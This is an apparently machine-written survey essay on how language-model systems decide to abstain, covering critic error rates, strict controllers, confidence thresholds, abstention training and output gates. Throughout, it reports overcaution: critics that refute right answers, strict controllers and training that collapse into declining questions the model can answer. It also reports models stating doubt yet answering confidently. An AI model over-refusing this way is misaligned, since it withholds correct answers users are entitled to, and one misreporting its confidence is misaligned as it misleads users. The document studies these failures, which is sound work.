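# Abstention and the choice of operating point when a critic is combined with a strict controller

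## The proposer, the critic, the controller and the problem they create

Large language models produce fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. One remedy is to have one component produce a candidate answer, another look for reasons to reject it, and a rule decide whether the user sees it. Developers have built such systems for olympiad mathematics, theoretical physics and graduate-level science questions. In each case they have to choose how readily the system declines to answer. A system that rarely declines passes its mistakes on to the user, but declining very often withholds correct answers and, past some point, makes the system useless.

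The *proposer* produces a candidate answer. The *critic* tries to refute that answer; papers also call it a verifier, reviewer, auditor or judge. The *controller* is the rule, usually ordinary program code, that turns the critic's verdict into an action. It can release the answer, send it back for revision, decline to answer, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person, which is called *deferral*.

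Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran a small system of this kind on 100 olympiad problems. One problem is to count the distinct circles through sets of three points in a triangle, and the reference answer is 17. The proposer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 17. The same model acted as the critic and was given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. It rejected the solution, citing the nine-point circle (a real object in triangle geometry) to argue that the count had to be smaller. The controller sent this critique to the proposer, which changed its answer to 7.

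A *strict controller* releases an answer only if every required check passes, and it never gives a best guess instead. Under that rule the user would have received no answer, which is better than 7 but worse than the 17 the system already had. *Solver Agent* (2026), for example, describes a theoretical physics system that uses a strict rule of this sort. It withholds its answer until a review of the whole solution is favourable, and any later change to the solution cancels the verdict.

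### Abstention, refusal, hedging and rephrasing

*Abstention* means declining because the answer is not well enough supported, whereas *refusal* means declining because an answer could do harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. The question "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" calls for abstention because the novel does not exist, while a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for refusal, even if the model could write an accurate one. A critic that looks for wrong answers is useful only for abstention.

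Much of the literature uses one word, abstention, both for declining to answer for lack of knowledge and for refusing a harmful request. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer and lists three grounds for it: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The two behaviours look alike from outside, and they are also related inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) compares the internal activations of six models on 213 matched sets of prompts, each with one unanswerable request, one harmful request and an acceptable counterpart to each. The shift from answerable to unanswerable pointed in much the same direction as the shift from harmless to harmful, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. But the two shifts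 were not interchangeable. A classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts also separated unanswerable from answerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy, while the reverse transfer reached only 58 to 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

For a release rule, a hedged answer counts as released because the user may still act on it. For example, "Probably 17, though I have not checked that the circles are distinct" still gives the user 17. Other definitions of abstention are broader. Wen and colleagues include expressions of uncertainty, and *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, instructs its automated judge to do the same when the uncertainty is high.

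A request to rephrase is also different, because the problem is in the question. Itai and colleagues give the example "When did the film Casino Royale come out?", which has no single answer until someone says which film. More evidence would not fix that. Usage is unsettled here too, since AbstentionBench counts pointing out a problem with the question as abstention, whereas Wen and colleagues class reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. Two published abstention rates may therefore count different behaviour, regardless of how each system came to decline.

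### Four outcomes and a count of 100 questions

The critic either refutes or passes each candidate answer, and it can make two kinds of error. A *false refutation* rejects a right answer, and a *missed refutation* passes a wrong one. The false refutation rate α is the share of right answers that the critic refutes, and the missed refutation rate β is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The base rate π is the share of the proposer's answers that are right.

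In Tanveer's experiment, the proposer got 52 of the 100 problems right. When the same model acted as critic, its verdicts were as follows (the counts for wrong answers are calculated from the reported totals).

| | Critic refutes | Critic passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 18 (false refutations) | 34 | 52 |
| Answer is wrong | 41 | 7 (missed refutations) | 48 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

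So π is 0.52, α is 18/52 or about 35%, and β is 7/48 or about 15%.

Tanveer's controller allowed one revision after a rejection. A strict controller acting on the same verdicts would have released 41 answers and declined 59 questions. Its *coverage*, the share of questions on which a system releases an answer, would be 41%, and its *selective risk*, the share of released answers that are wrong, would be 7/41, or about 17%. Without any critic, coverage would be 100% and selective risk 48%. The critic thus makes a released answer much more likely to be right, but the system also withholds more than a third of the right answers.

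Both measures come from selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies predictors with an option to abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the general definitions: coverage is the probability that the system answers, and selective risk is the expected loss given that it does. For one critic and a strict controller they reduce to

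coverage = π(1 − α) + (1 − π)β

selective risk = (1 − π)β / coverage

The *operating point* is the pair (α, β) at which a system runs. If π is known, the operating point can also be given as the resulting coverage and selective risk.

The same 100 solutions also went to a critic from a different model family, gpt-oss-20b. It refuted 1 right answer and 27 wrong ones, so α was about 2% and β about 44%. A strict controller acting on these verdicts would have had 72% coverage and 29% selective risk. However, a provider's rate limit cut off 16 of this critic's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. A controller that required a passed check would also have withheld those 16 answers, reducing coverage to 56%. The rule for handling missing verdicts is therefore part of the operating point, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

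The two critics differ in *strictness*, how readily a critic refutes. Raising strictness lowers β and raises α. They may also differ in *discrimination*, how well a critic separates right answers from wrong ones at a given strictness, but one operating point from each is not enough to tell.

The usual statistical names for the two errors are ambiguous because they depend on which verdict counts as "positive". In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the positive verdict is agreement with the proposer, so a false positive is a missed refutation. Tanveer's "recall" is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, which makes rejection the positive verdict. The debate paper also found more missed refutations than false ones in every pairing of models tested, so critics do not inherently refute too much. Developers who want a strict critic have to limit its false refutations.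 *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) states this aim formally for a critic of written proofs, which should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the rate of false refutations below a small tolerance. In the notation above, this means minimizing β subject to a cap on α.

### The problem as an essay of May 2026 states it

*A Speculative Neurosymbolic Blueprint for Truthful, Scientific, and Abstaining Machines* (2026), a personal essay published online, proposes a machine that would follow the scientific method rigidly and decline to answer when declining is the honest response. The machine consists of a large proposer, three to five small critics that look for different kinds of fault, and a controller written as ordinary code. Training rewards the critics for successful refutation and gives them no signal about whether users liked the answer. The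 controller has four end states: the answer is warranted, the answer is warranted with stated uncertainty, the evidence is insufficient and the system abstains, or the question is ill-posed and the system asks for a new wording. The essay deliberately leaves out a fifth state in which the system gives its best guess anyway.

The essay lists this problem as a failure mode. The critic can err in either direction, and combining an overly aggressive critic with a strict controller gives a system that "declines almost everything and is useless". The essay adds that "there is no abstract value for the right operating point."

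The design encourages this because a reward for refutation alone pushes a critic to refute more answers, including right ones, and a controller with no best-guess state declines to answer whenever a right answer is refuted. The essay also presents frequent declining as an honest consequence of rigour, which makes the fault harder to spot. In the count above, 41 of the 59 declined questions had wrong answers and were rightly declined, but the other 18 had right answers, and the user cannot tell the two groups apart.

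The right setting depends on V, the value lost when the system withholds a right answer, and c, the harm done when it releases a wrong one. The essay gives no numbers for either. A confidence score from the proposer would not be enough on its own to choose the setting. The score is useful only if it has good *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the proposer is right. According to the essay, calibration gets worse on unfamiliar questions, where abstention matters most.

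The essay states the problem clearly, but it contains no measurements and gives no evidence that the failure happens. It is explicitly speculative and presents its figures as a plausible design point, not as results from a built system.

A working system has come close to this outcome by another route. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran an automated prover on an open problem in coding theory. Three critics, each a different language model, had to approve a proof unanimously, and the controller recorded any technical failure as a non-approval. Twelve attempts reached the critics and none was approved. In ten of the twelve, one critic had returned an error or unreadable output, so approval was impossible before any critic had read the mathematics, and the system did not alert the operator. Declining may still have been correct every time, since the problem remains open. One critic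 approved three attempts that claimed to solve it, but no expert has judged them. The case shows that technical faults can produce a run of declines that looks the same as the result of rigorous checking. Xu and colleagues therefore want a critic's failure to give a verdict recorded separately from a rejection.

### What formal proof has and ordinary questions lack

The strict design works well in formal mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the essay cites as a precedent, generates candidate proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The *kernel* does the checking. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) describes it as a small, well-delimited part of a proof assistant that rechecks all proofs generated outside it. The kernel does not reject a valid formal proof, so α is zero, and such a system declines only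 when the proposer has found no proof. *ProofGap* (2026) has a similarly strict controller. The model may leave placeholders in a proof while it searches, but the controller accepts the result only after the model has filled every gap and the checker has replayed the whole proof.

The "never rejects" guarantee assumes enough computing time, and *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a Lean analysis of a trading card game, reports computational proofs on which the kernel stalled or timed out. β is also not quite zero. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that the rewrite that produced Lean 4 introduced bugs that let false statements through, and he built an independent checker partly in response. In July 2026, a release note in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) announced a fix for another such bug, which allowed a malicious program to get the kernel to accept any theorem.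 These faults are rare, and people find and fix them, so they are not comparable to a critic that rejects a third of the right answers.

Most questions have no such checker. As the essay observes, no proof assistant can determine whether a historical interpretation is sound or an engineering tradeoff wise. Translating ordinary reasoning into Lean does not reliably avoid this problem, because mistakes in the translation can reintroduce both errors. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses "error induction" for a valid step that becomes a false formal statement, and "silent correction" for an invalid step that becomes a true one.

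*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small errors in translating a statement into Lean can change its meaning. The sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" has an obvious Lean version. A second version omits the condition that the set is not empty, and it is false because an empty set has no point at which the function could attain a maximum. A third puts "there exists" and "for all" in the wrong order, which makes it trivially true. According to the paper, current translation pipelines accept all three. The kernel would then check proofs correctly, but against the wrong statement.

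Silent correction also happens in practice. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate roughly ten times as high. In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system corrected it because the Lean statement would not compile otherwise. This is why *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) keeps a language-model reviewer alongside its Lean checker. The checker confirms that the stated theorem has a proof, and the reviewer has to check whether the system has misinterpreted the problem.

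A weaker guarantee exists in theory for critics that work by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a prover answers a verifier's challenges over T rounds. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − p^T and a false one with probability at most q^T, where p and q are below 1. If q is one half, a false claim has at most about a one in a thousand chance of being accepted after ten rounds. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) applies this structure to ordinary language models but states that the guarantees do not carry over, because a language-model verifier can raise spurious objections and miss real flaws however many rounds it gets.

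On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the system had 77% coverage, and 84.2% of the answers it reported were right, a selective risk of about 16%. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 points lower, so roughly half of the answers it would have withheld were also right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, the answers the critic accepted in some weaker pairings of models were no more likely to be right than the ones it rejected.

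## How a language-model system decides to decline

To decide which answers to withhold, a developer can use a separate critic, tell the model to abstain when it is unsure, train it to abstain, compare a confidence score with a threshold, or put a gate between the model and the user. The model makes the decision when it is instructed or trained to abstain, while a threshold or gate is applied in ordinary code, where an operator can change the setting later.

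### Telling the model to abstain

The simplest method is to add a sentence to the prompt that allows or tells the model to say "I don't know". The model then either answers or abstains, and no other component checks that choice.

Without such a sentence, models often answer questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on more than 35,000 of them. In one, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern events too recent for the model's training data. The share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained ranged from nearly all in one dataset to nearly none in a dataset of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion.

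Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, probably because this training rewards correct final answers and gives no credit for saying that a question has no answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model and caused few unnecessary abstentions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

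Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer works less well. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only for a model that is at least 99% sure. On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Graduate-level science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no stated penalty and on 21% at a penalty of 100. On one school arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the wording was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

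### Comparing a confidence score with a threshold

With a threshold, the model usually answers first. A separate procedure then gives the answer a score, and the controller releases the answer if the score is at least τ and declines otherwise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, describe several ways to get the score:

- *Token probabilities.* The model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and the score is the average of their logarithms. This costs almost nothing extra.
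- *Stated confidence.* The model gives a number for how sure it is.
- *Self-verification.* The model sees its own answer and judges whether it is true. The score is the probability that it gives to "true".
- *Agreement among samples.* The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely they scatter, and a low value means high confidence.
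- *A probe.* A small classifier reads the model's internal activations, after training on answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

If τ is very high, the system releases nothing. Lowering τ raises coverage, and usually selective risk too, until the system answers everything and its risk equals the proposer's error rate, 1 − π. Changing τ alone therefore moves the same model along a curve of operating points. The shape of the curve depends only on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Calibration matters when someone wants to set τ in advance, for example at "90% sure", without labelled questions to test it on.

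A curve can still offer little choice of operating point if the confidence scores bunch together. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a method that also uses the model's stated confidence but decides whether to answer before the model has answered. In its "grounded" version, the model lists the pieces of information that the question requires and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average reaches the threshold τ, the model answers using the pieces it has accepted. For example, ratings of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 average 0.85, which passes at τ = 0.80 and fails at τ = 0.90. Across eleven models and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, raising τ from 0.50 to 0.80 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, while raising it to 0.90 lowered coverage to 87.6%.

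At that last setting, 8.9% of all questions received a wrong answer, down from 13.1% for a baseline that reasons step by step and always answers. The method abstained on 12.3% of questions, about 100 per model. The baseline got only 31.3% of those wrong, so the system withheld about 69 right answers for every 31 errors it caught. The ratings were informative, since abstaining at random would have caught an error only 13% of the time. But when the baseline is right on 87% of questions, abstaining based on even a fairly informative score withholds mostly right answers. Counting only these abstentions, the method is worthwhile if the harm c of a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times the value V of a right one.

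The grounded method lost fewer right answers for each wrong answer it avoided when the baseline was weaker. Şenol also ran five of the models on 300 open-ended factual questions, and the baseline got 41% of them wrong. The grounded method gave about 41 fewer wrong answers per model and about 10 fewer right ones. These are net figures, because some answers may have changed between the two prompts.

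The panel included two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. On the multiple-choice questions, each lost about six right answers per hundred questions to avoid about two wrong ones, a worse trade-off than the panel average. But this test is a poor guide to strong models. When asked directly, eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%, including GPT-5.5 and the far smaller Mistral 7B. Models this different should not score almost the same, so the test probably has a ceiling that hides their differences.

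### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Standard training on problems with checkable answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the attempts with the known solution, and the training update makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. With a larger λ, the trained model should answer only when it has a higher chance of being right.

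Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition mathematics for each value of λ. The table shows the results on 2,538 validation problems, with selective risk calculated from the other columns.

| λ | Right | Declined | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
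| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes about 5 wrong answers and about 1 right answer per hundred problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 wrong answers, but also 19 right ones.

On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, a smaller model trained at λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 steps, but on only 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, it eventually abstained on every puzzle. The paper's error rates for the puzzles at λ = 10 conflict (below 1% in the main text and 10 to 15% in an appendix), so it is safer to rely on the mathematics results.

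Each row of the table is a different model. An operator who has the λ = 5 model and wants higher coverage has to train another. Adding a threshold to the λ = 5 model can only lower coverage further, because an abstention contains no answer to release. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model with λ stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the whole range of λ, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

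Zhang and colleagues found that coverage changed even less with TruthRL, a method that scores right answers, abstentions and errors as +1, 0 and −1. When they retrained models with the reward for abstaining set to −0.5, 0 and +0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Those three rewards correspond to λ of one third, 1 and 3 under a conversion that Mohamadi and colleagues give, and coverage in the table also changes little over that range.

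### Comparing thresholds and training at the same coverage

It is hard to tell which of two methods abstains better when they answer different shares of questions. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers far fewer questions wrongly (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but it also answers far fewer correctly (about 5% against 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

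They therefore compared methods at *matched coverage*. They measured the coverage of a model trained to abstain, set τ on the competing system to give the same coverage, and compared the selective risks. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with TruthRL had 72.7% coverage and 16.2% risk. Before this training, the same model with a threshold on semantic entropy had 22.1% risk at that coverage, so training looked clearly better.

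But a trained model may have lower risk because it abstains on the right questions or because it has become better at answering them. At coverage C, the selective risk r splits exactly into these parts:

r = r₀/C − G_ans − ((1 − C)/C) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate of the starting model when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of that model's answers that the method corrects minus the number it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions released. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. A threshold doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero.

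Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, G_dis was 59.5% for a threshold on token probabilities, 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, and 84.3% for TruthRL. So a good confidence score identified wrong answers about as well as the trained model did. TruthRL's advantage was in G_ans, which averaged about 5%. That gain came from learning to answer better, which any training for accuracy might also achieve.

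To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the models only to answer correctly and then applied a threshold. The table gives the average selective risk at the same coverage as TruthRL with its default reward.

| Method | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Starting model, threshold on semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| Starting model, threshold on a probe | 31.5% |
| Model trained for accuracy, threshold on semantic entropy | 27.4% |
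| Model trained for accuracy, threshold on a probe | 26.0% |

Across all three versions of TruthRL, accuracy training with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. That average depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower. The two approaches are about equally good on this evidence, but accuracy training with a probe has the advantage that an operator can move the threshold. Two other methods of training models to abstain had risks 8 and 9 points higher than accuracy training with a probe.

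The quality of the score matters a great deal in this comparison. Mohamadi and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems against a threshold on the confidence stated by a model trained to express it in words. At λ = 10, their method released 66% of answers with a selective risk of 4.2%, while the threshold released only 45% with a higher risk of 5.7%. The stated confidence was also coarse, and thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 gave almost identical results. A trained model that beats a weak score may therefore not beat a good one, although nobody has shown that semantic entropy or a probe would have closed the gap on these problems.

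### How training can collapse into always abstaining

A penalty for errors can teach a model to abstain even on questions it can answer, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. The model that gave up on the logic puzzles at λ = 20 may be an example of this general problem.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of its training set and a 20% chance in the other half, and that λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4.5. Answering an easier question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a harder one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. The best policy is to answer the easier half and abstain on the rest. But a model that starts by answering everything averages about −1.5 points per question, while abstaining on everything earns 0, so training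 lowers the probability of answering. The same internal parameters govern the decision for both kinds of question, so the probability falls for the easier half too.

It then tends to stay down. For a single question, the learning signal on the choice between answering and abstaining is

p(1 − p) × [m − k(v − v₀)]

where p is the probability of answering, m is the average reward for answering, and v is the log-odds of answering, which started at v₀. The term with k comes from the *KL anchor*, a standard penalty that is meant to keep a model close to the version it started from. Both terms carry the factor p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 that factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.001 it is about 0.001. A model that almost never answers almost never finds out that answering would have paid, and the anchor that should pull it back has faded by the same proportion. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from −1.5 towards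 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

The collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share parameters, and abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards. In the example above, λ = 1 would break the first condition, because answering everything would score slightly above zero. The puzzles roughly fit this. Judging by the accuracy of the model trained at λ = 0, answering every puzzle would score slightly above zero at λ = 5, about −0.8 at λ = 10 and −2.4 at λ = 20.

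Che and colleagues also produced the collapse in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mixture they designed to meet the first condition. They tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and then recovered after more than 6,000, but they trained it only once. All of these results come from one family of models answering short factual questions.

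GRPO, a common training algorithm, adds a further distortion. It samples a group of attempts at each question and rescales their rewards relative to one another. If only one attempt answers and the rest abstain, its rescaled reward depends on whether the answer was right, but not on the size of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. This has the same effect as setting λ to 1. With an intended λ of 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but the rescaled rewards train it to answer whenever that chance is above 50%.

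The proposed fix is to remove abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence, and the system abstains only in use, when that confidence falls below a threshold. One part of the reward is the Brier score, 1 minus the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A second part rewards right answers, because the Brier score alone can favour a less accurate model. A model that is right 20% of the time and reports 20% scores 0.84 on average, but one that is always wrong and reports 0% scores 1. On the same kind of mixture, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 98% coverage with 94% accuracy. The experiments took the confidence from a probe, so it remains untested whether confidence stated in words would work as well. Zhang and colleagues also recommend, for other reasons, training the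 model to answer and deciding about abstention afterwards.

### Blocking the output with an external gate

A gate is code that can stop an answer regardless of the model's instructions or training. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one that needs no access to the model's internals. It averages three measurements, each between 0 and 1: the agreement among three samples, the similarity between the answers to the question and to a paraphrase of it, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate subtracts this average from 1 to get a *support deficit* and blocks the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55.

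Hintsanen compared the gate, an instruction to abstain, and the two together on 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. The documents supported an answer to 10 of the questions, so an ideal system would abstain on 80%. Each cell gives the percentages for accuracy, hallucination and abstention, in that order. Accuracy counts both right answers and correct abstentions.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
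|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62 / 38 / 42 | 70 / 30 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 30 |
| Instruction only | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 94 / 6 / 76 |
| Gate only | 80 / 20 / 60 | 82 / 18 / 62 | 76 / 24 / 56 |
| Both | 98 / 0 / 82 | 98 / 0 / 82 | 96 / 4 / 78 |

The instruction accounted for most of the system's success. With the two stronger models, its only error was abstaining on one of the ten answerable questions. The gate let all ten through, but it failed badly when two documents contradicted each other. The models tended to pick one document and repeat its claim consistently, and 70% of these questions passed the gate with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for such cases are 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for paraphrase similarity and 0.26 for word overlap. An answer with these values has a support deficit of about 0.54 and narrowly passes.

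Hintsanen concludes that the two mechanisms complement each other. The table only weakly supports this, since adding the gate changed nothing for the two stronger models and corrected one question out of 50 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Because either part could block an answer, the combination also kept the unnecessary abstention caused by the instruction.

A second test better supports using the gate as a backstop. It used 100 questions with no documents, and the models were supposed to abstain on every one. GPT-3.5-turbo followed that instruction on only 62, while the gate blocked all 100. However, the test counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The test shows that code enforces a rule more reliably than a weak model follows an instruction, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers the rule would block.

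The gate's three measurements favor answers that are consistent and overlap with the documents, but they don't test whether an answer is true. A model can be consistently wrong while quoting a bad source. Catching that kind of error requires a separate critic that examines the answer itself.

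## The critic's two errors and what strictness changes

A critic will often find something to doubt even in a right answer, so whether it refutes an answer depends on how much doubt it requires. In a simple model, each answer has a suspicion score, and the critic refutes every answer that scores above a cut-off. Wrong answers score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look sound. Lowering the cut-off makes the critic stricter.

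Many language-model critics give only a verdict, so nobody sees a score or sets a cut-off directly. Modelling the critic as a score with a cut-off is still useful, because changing its instructions can have much the same effect as moving the cut-off.

### Moving the cut-off

Suppose scores follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for right answers and 2.12 for wrong answers. A cut-off of 1.28 then gives a false refutation rate α of 10% and a missed refutation rate β of 20%. The table shows the results of applying five cut-offs to 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

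| Cut-off | α | β | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 2% | 47% | 18 | 47 | 5.1% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 32% | 45 | 32 | 3.6% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 20% | 90 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 10% | 180 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 3% | 360 | 3 | 0.6% |

Lowering the cut-off from 2.05 to 1.28 catches another 27 wrong answers and withholds another 72 right ones. Lowering it from 0.84 to 0.25 catches only 7 more wrong answers and withholds another 180 right ones. Each successive step withholds more right answers for every wrong one it catches, because the wrong answers that remain look more and more like right ones.

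*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language-model judges. A higher threshold for rejection keeps more valid solutions but lets more invalid ones through. The paper is about scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and experts can review whatever the judge passes, so it minimizes β under a cap on α. The critic of written proofs described earlier has the same aim.

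### The ROC curve and discrimination

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows every operating point a critic can reach by moving its cut-off. The horizontal axis is α, and the vertical axis is 1 − β, the share of wrong answers the critic refutes. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the critic refutes nothing, to the top right, where it refutes everything. The curve of a critic that refutes at random is the diagonal between those corners, and a good critic's curve rises steeply towards the top left.

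Changing strictness moves the operating point along one curve, while better discrimination gives the critic a higher curve. In the example above, moving the centre of the wrong answers' scores from 2.12 to 3 would reduce β from 20% to about 4% with α still at 10%, whereas changing the cut-off could reduce β only by raising α.

The area under the curve measures discrimination as the probability that the critic rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, report an area of about 0.90 for a trained checker of geometry answers on familiar kinds of problem, and 0.82 on a harder set. Different models generated the two sets of answers, so problem difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

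Citation checkers show how widely real critics differ. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used the same prompt to test how well twelve language models could pick out fabricated or incorrect references from a set of 1,119. Here, a false refutation means flagging a valid reference. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Valid references flagged (α) | Bad references caught (1 − β) |
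|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 91.1% |

Sonnet and DeepSeek caught the same share of bad references, but DeepSeek also flagged 70% of the valid ones, so it was worse at telling the two apart. Gemini and Sonnet are harder to compare, because Gemini made fewer false alarms but also caught far fewer bad references, which may only mean that it was less strict. Some small open-weight models caught nearly every bad reference, but they flagged more than 95% of all entries, so their flags carried almost no information about which references were bad.

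Kim and colleagues also tested four prompt wordings on 150 entries with four of the models. Changing only the wording shifted a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the models. Strictness therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and an α measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

The operating point can also move when the operator changes nothing. With the same prompt, Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of valid references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Kim and colleagues attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted service.

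### How the base rate affects refutations

The error rates α and β don't determine how often a refutation is right. That also depends on the base rate π.

Suppose a critic with α of 10% and β of 20% checks 1,000 answers, 900 of which are right. It refutes 90 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The system releases the remaining 810 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so selective risk falls from 10% to 2.4%. Someone who looked only at the refuted answers might still think the critic was useless, because 53% of its refutations are false.

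If only 600 answers are right, the same critic refutes 60 right answers and 320 wrong ones. Now only 16% of its refutations are false, although selective risk is much higher, at 13%. In general,

share of refutations that are false = πα / (πα + (1 − π)(1 − β))

Improving the proposer can therefore make an unchanged critic look worse. If 980 of the 1,000 answers were right, 86% of the refutations would be false.

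Citation checking at a conference is an extreme case. If 2% of references are bad, which Kim and colleagues treat as realistic, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct, even though it had the lowest false alarm rate of the twelve models. The most aggressive checkers would find fewer than one bad reference per 35 flags. A person has to check every flag, so α largely determines whether the tool is practical.

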